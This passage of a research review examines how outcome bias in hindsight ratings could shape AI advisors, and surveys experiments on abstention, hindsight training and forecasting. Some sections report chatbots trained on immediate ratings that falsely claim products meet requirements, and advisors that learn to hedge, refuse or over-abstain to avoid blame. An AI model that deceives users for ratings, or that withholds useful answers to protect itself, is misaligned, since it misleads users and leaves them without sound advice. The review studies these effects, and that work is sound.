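A luck bonus proportional to the difference between the payoff and its expected value averages zero, but a fixed bonus for success averages more for options that succeed more often, regardless of the stakes. If Frequent Winner's possible loss were ten times as large, its fair grade would fall but its average bonus would stay the same. A fixed penalty for failure has the same effect, because only the gap between the ratings for success and failure matters.

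Suppose the fair grades are the average grades on the earlier scale of one point per $1,000: 5.30 for Steady, 4.96 for Frequent Winner and 5.52 for Long Shot. If success means not losing money, Steady overtakes Long Shot once the bonus exceeds 0.275 points. If success means gaining at least $500, Frequent Winner ranks first once the bonus exceeds 1.4 points.

Raters may also punish losses more than they reward equal gains. Suppose ratings follow the money again, but each $1,000 lost lowers the rating by two points instead of one. Long Shot still comes first because its losses are only $100. It falls behind Steady only when losses count more than 3.75 times as much as gains. A fixed penalty for any loss, whatever its size, matters far more here, since anything above 0.275 points puts Steady ahead. Some of this caution may be justified, because a user who suffers twice as much from a loss as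 they benefit from an equal gain should get safer advice than one who cares only about the average.

The limits of the rating scale also affect how the advisors rank. If a gain of $1,000 already gets the top rating, Long Shot's $3,000 gain is rated no higher, and its average rating falls below Steady's. If a loss of $100 already gets the lowest rating, Frequent Winner's $1,000 loss is rated no lower, and its average rises just above Steady's.

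| How users rate | Steady | Frequent Winner | Long Shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the money | 5.30 | 4.96 | **5.52** |
| Approve if there is no loss | **100%** | 60% | 20% |
| Approve if the gain is at least $500 | 0% | **60%** | 20% |
| Fair grade, plus 1 point if there is no loss | **6.30** | 5.56 | 5.72 |
| Fair grade, plus 2 points if the gain is at least $500 | 5.30 | **6.16** | 5.92 |
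| Losses count double | 5.30 | 4.56 | **5.44** |
| Losses count four times | **5.30** | 3.76 | 5.28 |
| Top rating at a gain of $1,000 | **5.30** | 4.96 | 5.12 |
| Lowest rating at a loss of $100 | 5.30 | 5.32 | **5.52** |

### What an advisor would learn from the 1988 ratings

Baron and Hershey published average ratings for gambles with known odds, which can be used to estimate what an advisor would learn from real raters. They didn't calculate expected ratings, but these can be found by weighting each average by the probability of its outcome and adding the results.

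In the case described earlier, a man chooses between $200 for certain and an 80% chance of $300. If he gambles, his expected rating is 0.8 × 7.5 + 0.2 × (−6.5) = 4.7. If he takes the $200, he still learns how the gamble would have ended, so his expected rating is 0.8 × 9.3 + 0.2 × 15.1 ≈ 10.5. An advisor trained on these ratings would recommend the $200, although the gamble is worth $240 on average.

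In two other sets of cases, the safe option and the gamble had equal expected values. The tilt towards safety was even larger there:

| Safe option | Gamble | Expected rating, safe option | Expected rating, gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 80% chance of $300 | 10.5 | 4.7 |
| $100 | 50% chance of $200 | 15.3 | −3.0 |
| $20 | 10% chance of $200 | 14.0 | −3.6 |

In all three sets, students rated the gamble lower than the safe option, even when the gamble won or would have won. That outcome gave the gamble its highest ratings and the safe option its lowest. For the $100 choice, for example, the gamble averaged 3.0 and the safe option 12.4.

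Nobody rated these choices before the result, so the figures can't show how much of the tilt is outcome bias. Students may simply have thought the man should take the sure money. Baron and Hershey found evidence of this when they divided both chances in the first case by four, making the choice a 25% chance of $200 or a 20% chance of $300. According to expected-utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, this shouldn't change which option is better. But when the man chose the chance of $300, students now rated him 5.2 instead of −6.5 if he lost, and 12.6 instead of 7.5 if he won. The results were the same in both versions, so outcome bias alone can't explain the difference. Psychologists call this extra liking for sure things the certainty effect.

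The gambling cases also suggest that a fixed success bonus is only a rough model. Winning instead of losing raised ratings by 14.0 points when the chance of winning was 80%, 11.9 when it was 50%, 7.4 when it was 20% and 6.3 when it was 10%. Raters may partly excuse a loss that was likely from the start, which would reduce the penalty on plans like Long Shot. But the prizes and the rejected options also differed between these cases, and only 40 people rated them.

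One of the medical cases resembles defensive medicine, in which doctors order tests mainly to protect themselves from blame. A woman has a 5% chance of having a cancer, and she and her physician agree to treat it immediately only if the probability is at least 20%. An X-ray would detect 80% of cancers but would also give a false alarm for 20% of healthy patients. After a positive result, the probability of cancer would be:

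(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2) ≈ 17%

Even a positive X-ray therefore couldn't justify treatment, and the test has costs and dangers. Yet students gave a physician who ordered it 16.8 points when the woman turned out to be healthy and 11.2 when she had cancer. A physician who rightly skipped it got −1.0 and −9.3 in the same two cases. A later experiment found a similar preference for testing. Outcome bias can't be the main reason, because students rated ordering the useless test higher even when skipping it had turned out well. Ratings like these would still train a medical advisor to recommend unnecessary tests. They come from students, so they don't show how often real doctors order tests for this reason.

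### Hedging in words

An advisor can also avoid blame without recommending a safe plan. It can be vague, for example by saying that property often does well in the long run. It can add so many caveats that one of them covers any result, refuse to answer, or list the options and leave the choice to the user. In each case, a user who loses money will find it harder to point to a mistake in the advice.

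Suppose an advisor that makes no recommendation gets a neutral 5 points whatever happens, because the user sees the choice as their own. Recommending Steady would still score higher, since it never loses money. But if Long Shot were the only plan worth recommending, a fixed penalty of more than 0.65 points for a loss would make it better to recommend nothing. Evasive advice therefore has the greatest advantage on questions where every useful answer carries some risk, as is common in medicine and law.

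Baron and Hershey's first experiment gives some reason to think that passing the choice back would reduce blame. The outcome changed ratings by an average of 0.80 points when a physician had decided and 0.48 when the patient had. Aiyer and colleagues found a difference in the same direction. But participants in both studies rated whoever had made the decision, and neither study included a physician who had refused to advise, so the idea that refusing would protect the adviser is only an inference.

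A caveat or question is hedging when it protects the advisor but doesn't help the user decide. A good advisor would still mention that Long Shot loses money four times in five, and might ask whether the user could afford to lose $100, because the answer could change the recommendation. After a loss, a rater may struggle to tell useful warnings from hedging, because any warning looks wise.

### People judged by results

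Fund managers are a useful test of these predictions because investors can see their results and put much more new money into the top performers. A manager who is behind in June has little chance of attracting that money without taking more risk. *Of Tournaments and Temptations* (Brown, Harlow and Starks, 1996) studied 334 growth funds from 1976 to 1991. In the rest of the year, funds that were losing at mid-year tended to raise their volatility (how widely their returns varied) more than the winners did.

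This looks like the losers taking more risk, but it could also be the winners becoming more careful. Chen, Hughson and Stoughton (2024), in *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments*, modelled a contest in which only the top fund wins a prize and extra risk doesn't change average returns. With three or more funds, every manager starts by taking as much risk as possible, because whoever gets ahead can then play safe. In the final period, the managers who are behind keep taking maximum risk. The leader cuts risk only if the lead is large enough, since one of several rivals could easily have a lucky run.

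Data from 1999 to 2022 supported the prediction about leaders. Compared with funds in the middle, leading funds reduced their annualised volatility by 0.42 percentage points after mid-year, and those with the largest leads reduced it most. But trailing funds also reduced theirs, by 0.34 points, which the model doesn't predict. Chen and colleagues suggest that managers who are far behind may fear losing their jobs.

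That explanation fits the account of approval bars, because a manager may face one bar for attracting new money and a much lower one for keeping the job. *Fund Family Tournament and Performance Consequences*, a study of British unit trusts, found that mid-year winners raised their risk more than losers did in falling markets, and similarly attributes this to the losers' greater worry about their jobs. But neither study observed managers' motives directly.

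A forecasting contest with a single prize can reward exaggeration in the same way. Suppose 100 forecasters all believe that an event has a 70% chance, and the prize goes to whoever has the best Brier score on that event. If they all say 70% and the tie is broken by lot, each has a 1% chance of winning. If one says 100% instead, that forecaster has a 70% chance of winning, although their expected squared error rises from 0.21 to 0.30. Even saying 0% would give them a 30% chance. Xu and colleagues point out that proper scoring rules discourage unjustified confidence, but this depends on forecasters caring about their average score. Real contestants may not follow the incentive to exaggerate.

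Judging people by results can also work well. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned forecasters in a ten-month geopolitical tournament to different kinds of accountability. They scored one group only on accuracy, another on process, and a third on both. The process scores depended partly on how useful other trained forecasters found a forecaster's written reasoning, and partly on activity such as updating forecasts and following news links.

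The researchers averaged the forecasts within each group and calculated Brier scores on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 2. The group judged on accuracy scored 0.28, the group judged on process scored 0.33, and the group judged on both scored 0.30. So the group judged only on accuracy made the best forecasts, even though luck affected how each question turned out.

The Brier score probably helped because it changes gradually with the stated probability, so it penalises both needless vagueness and false confidence. Forecasters could also answer up to 137 questions, which gave luck a chance to average out. A user's thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single investment has neither advantage.

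The process scores may also have been a poor measure of good thinking, since people earned credit for activities such as adding links. Chang and colleagues had expected people judged on process to follow standard practices, partly because this gives them a defence if the forecast turns out badly. An advisor trained on ex-ante judgments could learn to hedge in a similar way if raters rewarded conventional advice over good advice.

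### Language models that guess or abstain

Developers can more directly test how incentives affect language models by changing the reward and retraining the same model. Most of this research concerns factual questions. A model that doesn't know the answer can gamble by guessing, or it can say "I don't know", which researchers call abstaining.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models keep stating falsehoods confidently partly because most tests reward guessing. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, a model with a 10% chance of being right scores an average of 0.1 points by guessing and none by abstaining. Abstaining is therefore never the best choice, however unsure the model is. Nine of the ten popular tests that the researchers examined worked this way.

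Taking away points for errors changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs L points, a model that is right with probability p expects p − L(1 − p) points from guessing. This is better than abstaining when:

p > L / (1 + L)

A penalty of one point makes guessing worthwhile only above 50% confidence, a penalty of three above 75%, and a penalty of nine above 90%.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues later showed, in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), how the choice of score could affect which methods developers adopt. They put 4,326 factual questions to four models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In one condition, each model answered twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. This reduced GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the method. With a one-point penalty for errors, however, the method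 raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.28. The other three models showed the same pattern.

That experiment compared ways of using finished models, whereas Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, trained two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, with different rewards. A simple reward gave one point for a correct answer and nothing otherwise. Another gave one point for a correct answer, zero for abstaining and −1 for an error. Their method, KARL, rewarded abstaining only when none of the model's several attempts at a question was correct. During its first stage, it also used the simple reward for some questions. The table shows results on NaturalQuestions, a set of factual questions.

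| Model | Reward | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | No extra training | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% |
| Llama | Credit only for correct answers | 56.3% | 0% | 43.7% |
| Llama | Penalty for errors | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% |
| Llama | KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% |
| Qwen | No extra training | 23.0% | 32.5% | 44.5% |
| Qwen | Credit only for correct answers | 37.0% | 0% | 63.0% |
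| Qwen | Penalty for errors | 11.9% | 83.0% | 5.1% |

When only correct answers earned credit, neither model abstained. When errors carried a penalty, Llama abstained on more than half of the questions and Qwen on 83%, and both answered fewer questions correctly than they had before the extra training.

Some of this caution was excessive even for maximizing the reward. Llama's average reward, multiplied by 100, is its percentage of correct answers minus its percentage of wrong ones. This was 23.4 after training with the penalty but 26.0 after KARL, so answering more questions could have earned more. Gao and colleagues attribute the problem to how GRPO compares answers to the same question. Early in training, many groups of answers contain only errors and abstentions, and in those groups abstaining always earns more than answering. The model can learn to abstain on everything before it discovers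 which questions it could answer. Once every answer in a group is an abstention, all get the same reward and learning stops.

The size of the effect varies between experiments. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) had introduced the same penalty with the same training method in *TruthRL*. They argued that their models abstained because they recognised the limits of their knowledge, not because they were too cautious. Their version of Qwen abstained on about 52% of NaturalQuestions, far less than the 83% in Gao and colleagues' experiment. When abstaining earned no credit, Wei and colleagues' models almost never abstained.

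These experiments show that the shape of a reward can push the same model towards guessing or excessive caution. That users' hindsight ratings would have the same effect on advice is an inference. The incentive's arithmetic is the same in both cases, but a wrong answer to a factual question reveals that the model didn't know the answer, whereas a loss on a good investment may reveal nothing about the advice.

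Later work has added other causes of confident errors. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) accepts the grading argument and adds that reward models may favour long, confident answers over accurate ones. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) lists three complementary explanations: the grading argument, a mathematical proof that no language model can be right on every possible input, and human raters' preference for answers that agree with them. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's summary of the 2025 paper that made the grading argument, answers the claim that such errors are inevitable by noting that a model can abstain.

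If raters like confidence and agreement, ratings given straight after a conversation would discourage vague advice, but hindsight ratings would encourage it if raters mark down advice that led to losses. An advisor trained on both kinds of rating could learn to sound confident while recommending only safe options.

Kalai and colleagues mainly propose stating the scoring rule in the question, for example by telling the model to answer only if it is more than 75% sure. They acknowledge that users seldom give such instructions. For advice, a confidence threshold also ignores how much the user stands to gain or lose. If a user asked only for plans with at least a 75% chance of making money, the advisor would have to recommend Steady, even if the user cared only about the average payoff, which is higher for Long Shot.

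## What has training on hindsight feedback achieved so far?

Ratings given after a result can push an advisor towards gambling or hedging, but an advisor can raise ratings given beforehand by making false promises. Liang and colleagues showed the second problem in the simulated shopping task described earlier, where training on hindsight comparisons made a chatbot more honest. Other researchers have trained models to forecast real events and rewarded them when the results came in. Chance plays a large part in the forecasts but little part in the shopping task.

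### Why an advisor might inflate expectations

A user who rates a chatbot's advice right away has to guess how it will turn out, and that guess depends partly on what the chatbot said. The chatbot can therefore get higher ratings by giving better advice or by making the user more optimistic.

Liang and colleagues express this with two values. Let s be the state of the world after the conversation and z the user's state of mind. EU(s, z) is the benefit the user will get on average from then on, given how someone in that state of mind would act.

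Foresight value = average of EU(s, z), weighting each s by how probable the user thinks it is

Hindsight value = average of EU(s, z), weighting each s by how probable a simulator makes it

Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, and the one on offer doesn't have it. Buying a suitable set is worth 1, buying an unsuitable one −1, and buying nothing 0. If the chatbot tells the truth, the customer buys nothing, and the foresight and hindsight values are both 0. If it lies and the customer becomes 95% sure that the set is suitable, the customer buys it. The lie raises the foresight value to 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, so training on immediate ratings rewards it, but the hindsight value, with an accurate simulator, falls to −1.

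The conversation still affects the hindsight value, because it affects whether the customer buys, but it can't change the television. The simulator doesn't have to be accurate for this to work, as long as the conversation isn't part of its input. Its mistakes are then unrelated to what the chatbot said, so the chatbot gains nothing by exaggerating.

The method has two versions. With partial hindsight, the judge learns only some of what the customer would want to know, such as whether the chosen product met the requirement. With oracle hindsight, the judge learns all of it, including the facts about the products the customer turned down.

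### How much of the future the judge has to see

An appendix to the paper asks how far ahead the judge has to look. Benefits that arrive later count for less, by a factor γ (between 0 and 1) for each step of time. If the judge sees N steps and the benefit at each step lies between a minimum and a maximum, the part the judge misses can change the comparison of two conversations by at most:

γ^(N+1) × (maximum − minimum) / (1 − γ)

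Each extra step multiplies this limit by γ, so with γ = 0.9, about seven more steps halve it. Liang and colleagues conclude that enough hindsight brings the judge's choices arbitrarily close to those of a judge who has seen everything that followed.

The theorem assumes that the judge is more likely to prefer whichever conversation led to the larger benefit. It doesn't remove luck, because a judge who has seen everything that followed has still seen only one possible outcome. The hindsight value is an average over possible outcomes, and averaging over many simulated outcomes could approximate it better.

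### Shopping, restaurants and courses

Each simulated customer had one essential requirement, and each product had a price and eight features. Liang and colleagues measured success with a score they call true utility. A customer who bought nothing scored 0, and one who bought an unsuitable product scored −1. A customer who bought a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so buying the cheapest one scored 1.

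The researchers trained copies of Llama 2 7B, a small open model, with two methods, PPO and DPO. PPO uses a separate reward model, while DPO trains the chatbot directly on the comparisons. Llama 3.1 70B, a much larger model, was the judge and, in all but one row of the table, also the simulator. Satisfaction is scored from −1 to 1.

| Training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
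| PPO, partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO, partial hindsight, small model as simulator | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| DPO, immediate feedback | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

After training on immediate feedback, the chatbot got almost perfect ratings while leaving customers worse off than if they had walked out of the shop. Hindsight training made customers' true utility positive. It still worked when the small model behind the chatbot also simulated the results, which fits the argument that the simulator's mistakes do little harm if they are unrelated to the conversation.

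Under partial hindsight, customers never learn about the other products, so they can't mark a chatbot down for leaving out a better one. In one test, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, and the listing for a third, at $584, didn't specify. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback wrongly claimed that the $584 model had them. The one trained on partial hindsight told the customer that only the $950 model did, so the customer overpaid by $180. In the experiments with Llama 2, oracle hindsight brought ratings into line with true utility, whereas partial hindsight only narrowed the gap.

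The researchers repeated the comparison with restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses, using Llama 3 8B. Training on immediate feedback again raised satisfaction but lowered true utility, while training on hindsight feedback raised true utility substantially. The effects also extended beyond advice. After training only on shopping, the hindsight version of Llama 3 8B averaged 50% on tests for made-up information, compared with 44% before training and 43% after training on immediate feedback.

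### The study with human shoppers

Simulated customers might be easier to fool than real ones, so Liang and colleagues also recruited 200 people online. In each of 10 shopping scenarios, 10 people got answers from a chatbot trained on immediate feedback and 10 from one trained on partial hindsight. Participants asked about features and prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

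| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate satisfaction (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight satisfaction (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

Participants couldn't tell at first which chatbot was better. Those who had used the one trained on immediate feedback lowered their ratings by 1.09 points on average after they learned the facts, while the average rating from those who had used the other chatbot hardly changed. A developer who collected only immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer the more honest chatbot.

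The differences are large, but the study used only 10 scenarios, a small sample of the conversations people have with advisors. Participants were also shopping for an assigned requirement and had none of their own money at stake. The study didn't include the original, untrained chatbot, so it can't show how much of the gap comes from hindsight training helping and how much from training on immediate feedback doing harm. In the simulations, true utility rose during hindsight training and fell during training on immediate feedback.

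### What the shopping task leaves out

Buyers in this study later learned whether the television had 8K resolution, which was already fixed when they bought it and which the chatbot could look up. Whether a recommendation succeeds therefore depends almost entirely on whether it was accurate, so a single result is much stronger evidence than in the earlier Bayesian example.

In the study's task, no television breaks down by accident and no sound recommendation ends badly. The closest thing to chance is a feature that the listing doesn't specify, and the published averages combine those cases with the rest. Participants had fair evidence for marking the dishonest chatbot down, so their ratings don't show how they would have treated a chatbot that was merely unlucky. The study is good evidence that hindsight exposes false claims, but it doesn't test whether hindsight ratings teach an advisor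 to handle risk well.

### Training on real events

Training on forecasts has the opposite strengths, because luck affects every result. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on 10,000 questions from Polymarket, a market where people trade shares that pay $1 if an event happens. A share's price therefore serves as the traders' estimate of the event's probability. The researchers later added 100,000 questions that a language model had written from sources such as news articles. For each question, DeepSeek-R1 read headlines from before the event, stated a probability, and received a reward based on the Brier score.

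The table shows results on 1,265 later questions. Lower is better in both columns, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25. ReMax and modified GRPO are training algorithms that, unlike standard GRPO, don't divide rewards by their spread.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| After ReMax (seven forecasts combined) | 0.190 | 0.062 |
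| After modified GRPO | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Training a small model on single results, each partly luck, made it more accurate than o1, a leading model at the time, but still clearly less accurate than the market. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) tested general-purpose models on 1,367 events and found that the models absorbed new information more slowly than markets as the result approached, which may contribute to this gap.

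Turtel and colleagues also simulated a bet on every question. They bought a share that paid out if the event happened when the model's probability was above the market price, and bet against the event otherwise. They added a cent to the price of each bet for trading costs. Bets based on the ReMax model's forecasts cost $433 and made a profit of $52, a return of 12%, compared with a profit of $39 for o1. A forecaster can be less accurate than the market overall and still profit if its forecasts contain information that the price doesn't reflect. Most of the profit came from the most uncertain questions, with market prices between 40 and 60 cents.

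Luck alone probably doesn't explain the profit. If the questions were independent and the prices accurate, chance would typically move the total by about √(1,265 × 0.151) ≈ $14 in either direction. But many Polymarket questions concern related events, so chance could move the total further. The simulation also assumes that a trader can always buy at the last quoted price.

The experiment also confirmed on real events that the training algorithm matters. After standard GRPO, 39.3% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, including some of exactly 0% or 100%. When GRPO's division by spread was removed, only 7.9% were that extreme. The researchers had to show the model each question only once, because a model that saw a question again after training on the answer learned what had happened instead of how to forecast.

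### Forecasters trained in 2026

Later projects have mostly found the same improvement with larger models or different data. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* describes how the forecasting company Mantic trained the open model gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions. On a scale where always saying 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100, the model's score rose from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above Gemini 3 Pro's. Without Mantic's prepared research and forecasting tools, it gained 3 points instead of 7.

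Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained the same model with five proper scoring rules, all of which in theory reward honest probabilities. Calibration error fell from 0.110 to 0.043 with the logarithmic score, but only to 0.095 with a score that gives most weight to forecasts near 50%. The Brier score produced the best accuracy. The main comparison used one training run per rule, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. Still, the results suggest that a model can learn poorly from a reward that is correct on average, because it learns from a limited number of examples.

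In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained three small models on events that hadn't happened yet. Every evening the models searched the web and made forecasts for the next day, and the system rewarded them a day later. Accuracy, Brier scores and calibration generally improved over eight days. However, the system discarded about 36% of questions because it couldn't retrieve a result at the scheduled time. Discarding them would distort what the models learned if, for example, bad results took longer to appear than good ones. A developer who waits for users to report back would face the same problem.

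Better calibration doesn't guarantee useful forecasts. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on 2,113 Polymarket questions, letting it run its own searches. Its calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128, and its Brier score of 0.254 narrowly beat Claude Opus 4.5's 0.256. But always answering 50% would have scored better, at 0.250, and the market scored 0.189. The questions were hard because the researchers had left out those on which traders were nearly certain, and the models couldn't see the market price.

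Training on single results has also failed. Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026), in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, trained a model to estimate a team's chance of winning during American football games. Rewarding it according to who won didn't work. They attribute this to the noise in a single result and to damage that training did to the model's written reasoning. They then replaced the result with the share of past teams that had won from a similar position, and either protected the reasoning from the training updates or left it out. With these changes, the model matched the betting market's calibration. Another reason for the failure may be that every play in a game shares the same final result, so one upset affects many training examples, whereas the other projects mostly used separate events.

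### From forecasts to advice

These experiments show that a model can learn about odds from lucky and unlucky results, but not that it could do so from people's ratings, because nobody rates the forecasts. In the scoring-rule experiment, for instance, a separate system that didn't see the forecast decided whether each event had happened, and a formula calculated the reward, so outcome bias couldn't affect it. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) describes agents trained on scores that another language model assigned using a list of criteria. That kind of judge could show outcome bias if it knew the results.

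Advice also gives developers less information than a forecast does. Once an event has happened, a developer can score any probability the model might have stated. After a user follows a recommendation, the developer often sees only how that option turned out. Advice is also meant to influence what the user does, whereas a forecast usually has little influence on the event. Even for forecasting systems, Xu and colleagues list feedback between forecasts and the outcomes they predict as an open problem.

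An experiment could combine the two lines of research by adding chance to the shopping task. Suppose a suitable television costs $900 and the shop offers a guarantee for $100. With the guarantee, the customer pays $1,000 whatever happens. Without it, the customer may have to pay for a repair. The chatbot, the customer and the judge all know the odds, and the customer cares only about the average cost. The researcher then varies the spread of results while keeping that average the same:

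| Chance of a fault | Cost of repair | Average cost without guarantee | How often going without is cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $180 | $1,080 | 0% |
| 50% | $360 | $1,080 | 50% |
| 20% | $900 | $1,080 | 80% |

In every row, buying the guarantee saves $80 on average. But a judge who looks only at the final cost would consider it a waste of money half the time in the second row and four times in five in the third. The researcher could train separate copies of the chatbot on immediate ratings, on comparisons made after one simulated result, on hindsight scores proportional to the money, and on comparisons by judges who see the odds but not the result. If an advisor learns from comparisons as the earlier calculations predict, the copy trained on comparisons made after one simulated result would recommend the guarantee in the first row and advise against it in the third.

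The test should measure honesty about the products separately from the quality of the recommendations, since hindsight training could improve one and worsen the other. It should also score recommendations by their expected cost, not by what happened to each customer.

Deployed advisors would provide more realistic evidence, but a brief search of the research literature found no report of one trained on ratings that users gave after acting on its advice. Liang and colleagues cite Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus, which collects ratings of the conversation itself, as an example of current practice. Companies rarely publish details of their training data, so some may already use delayed ratings without reporting it.

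## Can raters be kept from being swayed by results?

A developer collecting delayed ratings can withhold the result from raters, or reveal it and try to limit its influence by changing when raters see it or what the form asks. Most experiments on these options used courtroom stories or games with small stakes and measured blame, punishment or rewards, so their results apply only indirectly to ratings of AI advice.

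### Hide the result

Raters who don't know the result can't be influenced by it. In one version of the dice game described earlier, Brownback and Kuhn had principals choose punishments before learning how the die landed. The principals' punishments were twice as responsive to how many winning numbers the agent had bought. This matters because badly aimed punishment did harm. An extra dollar of punishment led agents who had bought fewer than the maximum to buy 0.12 more numbers in the next round, but it led those who had already bought the maximum to buy 0.19 fewer.

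But people usually look at results when they can. In another version, principals could choose whether to see the roll before punishing. Nearly 90% looked when it was free, and 30% were willing to pay to look. Many raters would also look if they had the choice, so a developer has to remove the result from what they see.

The party being judged shouldn't control the information either. When agents could decide whether principals saw the roll, they were nearly twice as likely to reveal good luck as bad luck. A company that mostly sought feedback from users whose plans had worked out would skew its ratings in the same way.

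The main drawback of hiding results is that it can also hide evidence raters could fairly use, such as the building work that a chatbot left out of its summary of a flat. Raters who see only the conversation may also believe false promises, as customers did in the shopping experiments. They need the listing, the product table or the odds from an independent source, which makes each rating slower and more expensive. Hiding can also fail unnoticed if a user's later description hints at the result or a model judge learned it in training.

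### Record a rating before the result

A developer can ask for a rating, lock it, and then reveal the result. With a stored conversation this takes one sitting, because the result can stay hidden until the rater submits the first rating. The result can't affect the locked rating, but it may still bias a second one.

Kneer and Skoczeń tested whether estimating probabilities beforehand makes people's later judgments less swayed by the outcome. They used the flood story and a second story, in which a man tests a repaired car by speeding through an intersection. He either meets nobody or hits another car and injures its driver. The table shows the size of the ending's effect (Cohen's d) on blame and punishment with no remedy and with each of four remedies.

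| Remedy | Blame, flood | Blame, speeding | Punishment, flood | Punishment, speeding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.52 | 1.18 | 1.45 |
| Estimate probabilities first | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Read both possible endings | 0.48 | no clear effect | 0.44 | 0.91 |
| Expert states the odds | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 1.12 |
| Judge both cases side by side | 0.49 | below 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.74 |

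Estimating probabilities first was the least effective remedy for blame. In the flood experiment, 175 people estimated the chance of a flood, learned the ending and estimated again. The ending still shifted their second estimates (d = 0.57, compared with 0.66 among people who gave only one estimate). Across both stories, estimating first reduced the ending's effect on punishment but did not clearly reduce its effect on blame or negligence.

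Participants didn't judge the farmer's conduct until they knew the ending, so the experiment doesn't test a locked rating of the decision itself. Showing raters their earlier rating and having them justify any change might work better, but it could also make them defend a wrong first rating.

### Show the odds or the other ending

Kneer and Skoczeń told another 169 people that an expert witness had put the chance of a flood at 5%. The outcome then had no clear effect on their probability estimates or negligence ratings, and its effect on blame fell by almost half. But more than half of these participants still put the probability above 5%, so showing the figure more clearly might have helped more.

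This remedy needs reliable odds, but few real decisions come with them. Raters may also trust bad odds. Kneer and Skoczeń warn that courts should choose their experts carefully because their testimony has so much influence. If an AI advisor supplied the odds for its own evaluation, it could earn better ratings by overstating the chance of success, so the odds should come from a separate source, ideally one that recorded them before the result.

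An easier remedy is to describe what else could have happened. In an experiment with 321 people, some read only one ending to the flood story, while others read both and learned which had occurred. Reading both reduced the outcome's effect on blame from 0.94 to 0.48 and on punishment from 1.22 to 0.44. It also left no clear effect on ratings of probability or negligence.

Telling raters about an outcome that didn't happen can mislead them if they aren't told how likely it was. After a lottery ticket loses, a reminder that it could have won a million dollars makes a bad purchase look better. Raters should therefore see each possible outcome of the option the user chose, along with its probability. They should not see how a rejected option turned out, because that information affected ratings in Baron and Hershey's gambling cases.

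Even raters who accept that a decision was good may be upset by a loss. In *Can advisors eliminate the outcome bias in judgements and outcome-based emotions?*, people made investment decisions with or without advice, and chance determined their payoffs. Advice that clearly established how good a decision was could eliminate outcome bias in ratings of the decision's quality, especially after bad results. But among people who rated their decisions equally, those who had received advice reacted more emotionally to bad results. A rating form should therefore ask separately about satisfaction and the quality of the advice.

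### Compare a lucky and an unlucky case

Side-by-side comparison works well when the two decisions are identical. Most of Kneer and Skoczeń's participants blamed the lucky and unlucky farmers equally. In the speeding story, 86% blamed the two drivers equally, but only 48% thought the drivers deserved the same punishment.

Sezer, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming the outcome bias*, found the opposite when the decisions differed. Participants judged someone whose fair intentions led to a bad result, someone whose selfish intentions led to a good one, or both together. Judging the two together increased the influence of results, which the researchers had expected it to reduce. People recommending how to divide funds between investment managers were also more biased when they judged the managers together. Drawing attention to intentions before revealing the results helped people who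 judged both overcome the bias, which suggests that comparing two people had made their intentions harder to take into account.

Concerns about data in other papers by one of the authors, Francesca Gino, led her co-authors to disclose who had handled the data in their joint work. According to the website Many Co-Authors, which published these disclosures, Sezer and Zhang collected and analysed the data for all the experiments in this paper, and Gino wasn't involved in the data collection.

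The two sets of findings are compatible. If only the outcomes differ, a rater can easily see that the decisions deserve the same grade. If the decisions differ too, the rater has to weigh both differences at once, and the outcomes may be easier to compare than the reasoning.

Developers usually train reward models on comparisons between different answers, which are closer to Sezer and colleagues' design. Showing the results of both answers could therefore increase the bias. Pairs of identical advice wouldn't teach a reward model which advice is better, because the correct verdict is always a tie. They would be more useful for training raters, or for finding out which raters respond to luck.

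### Warn the raters

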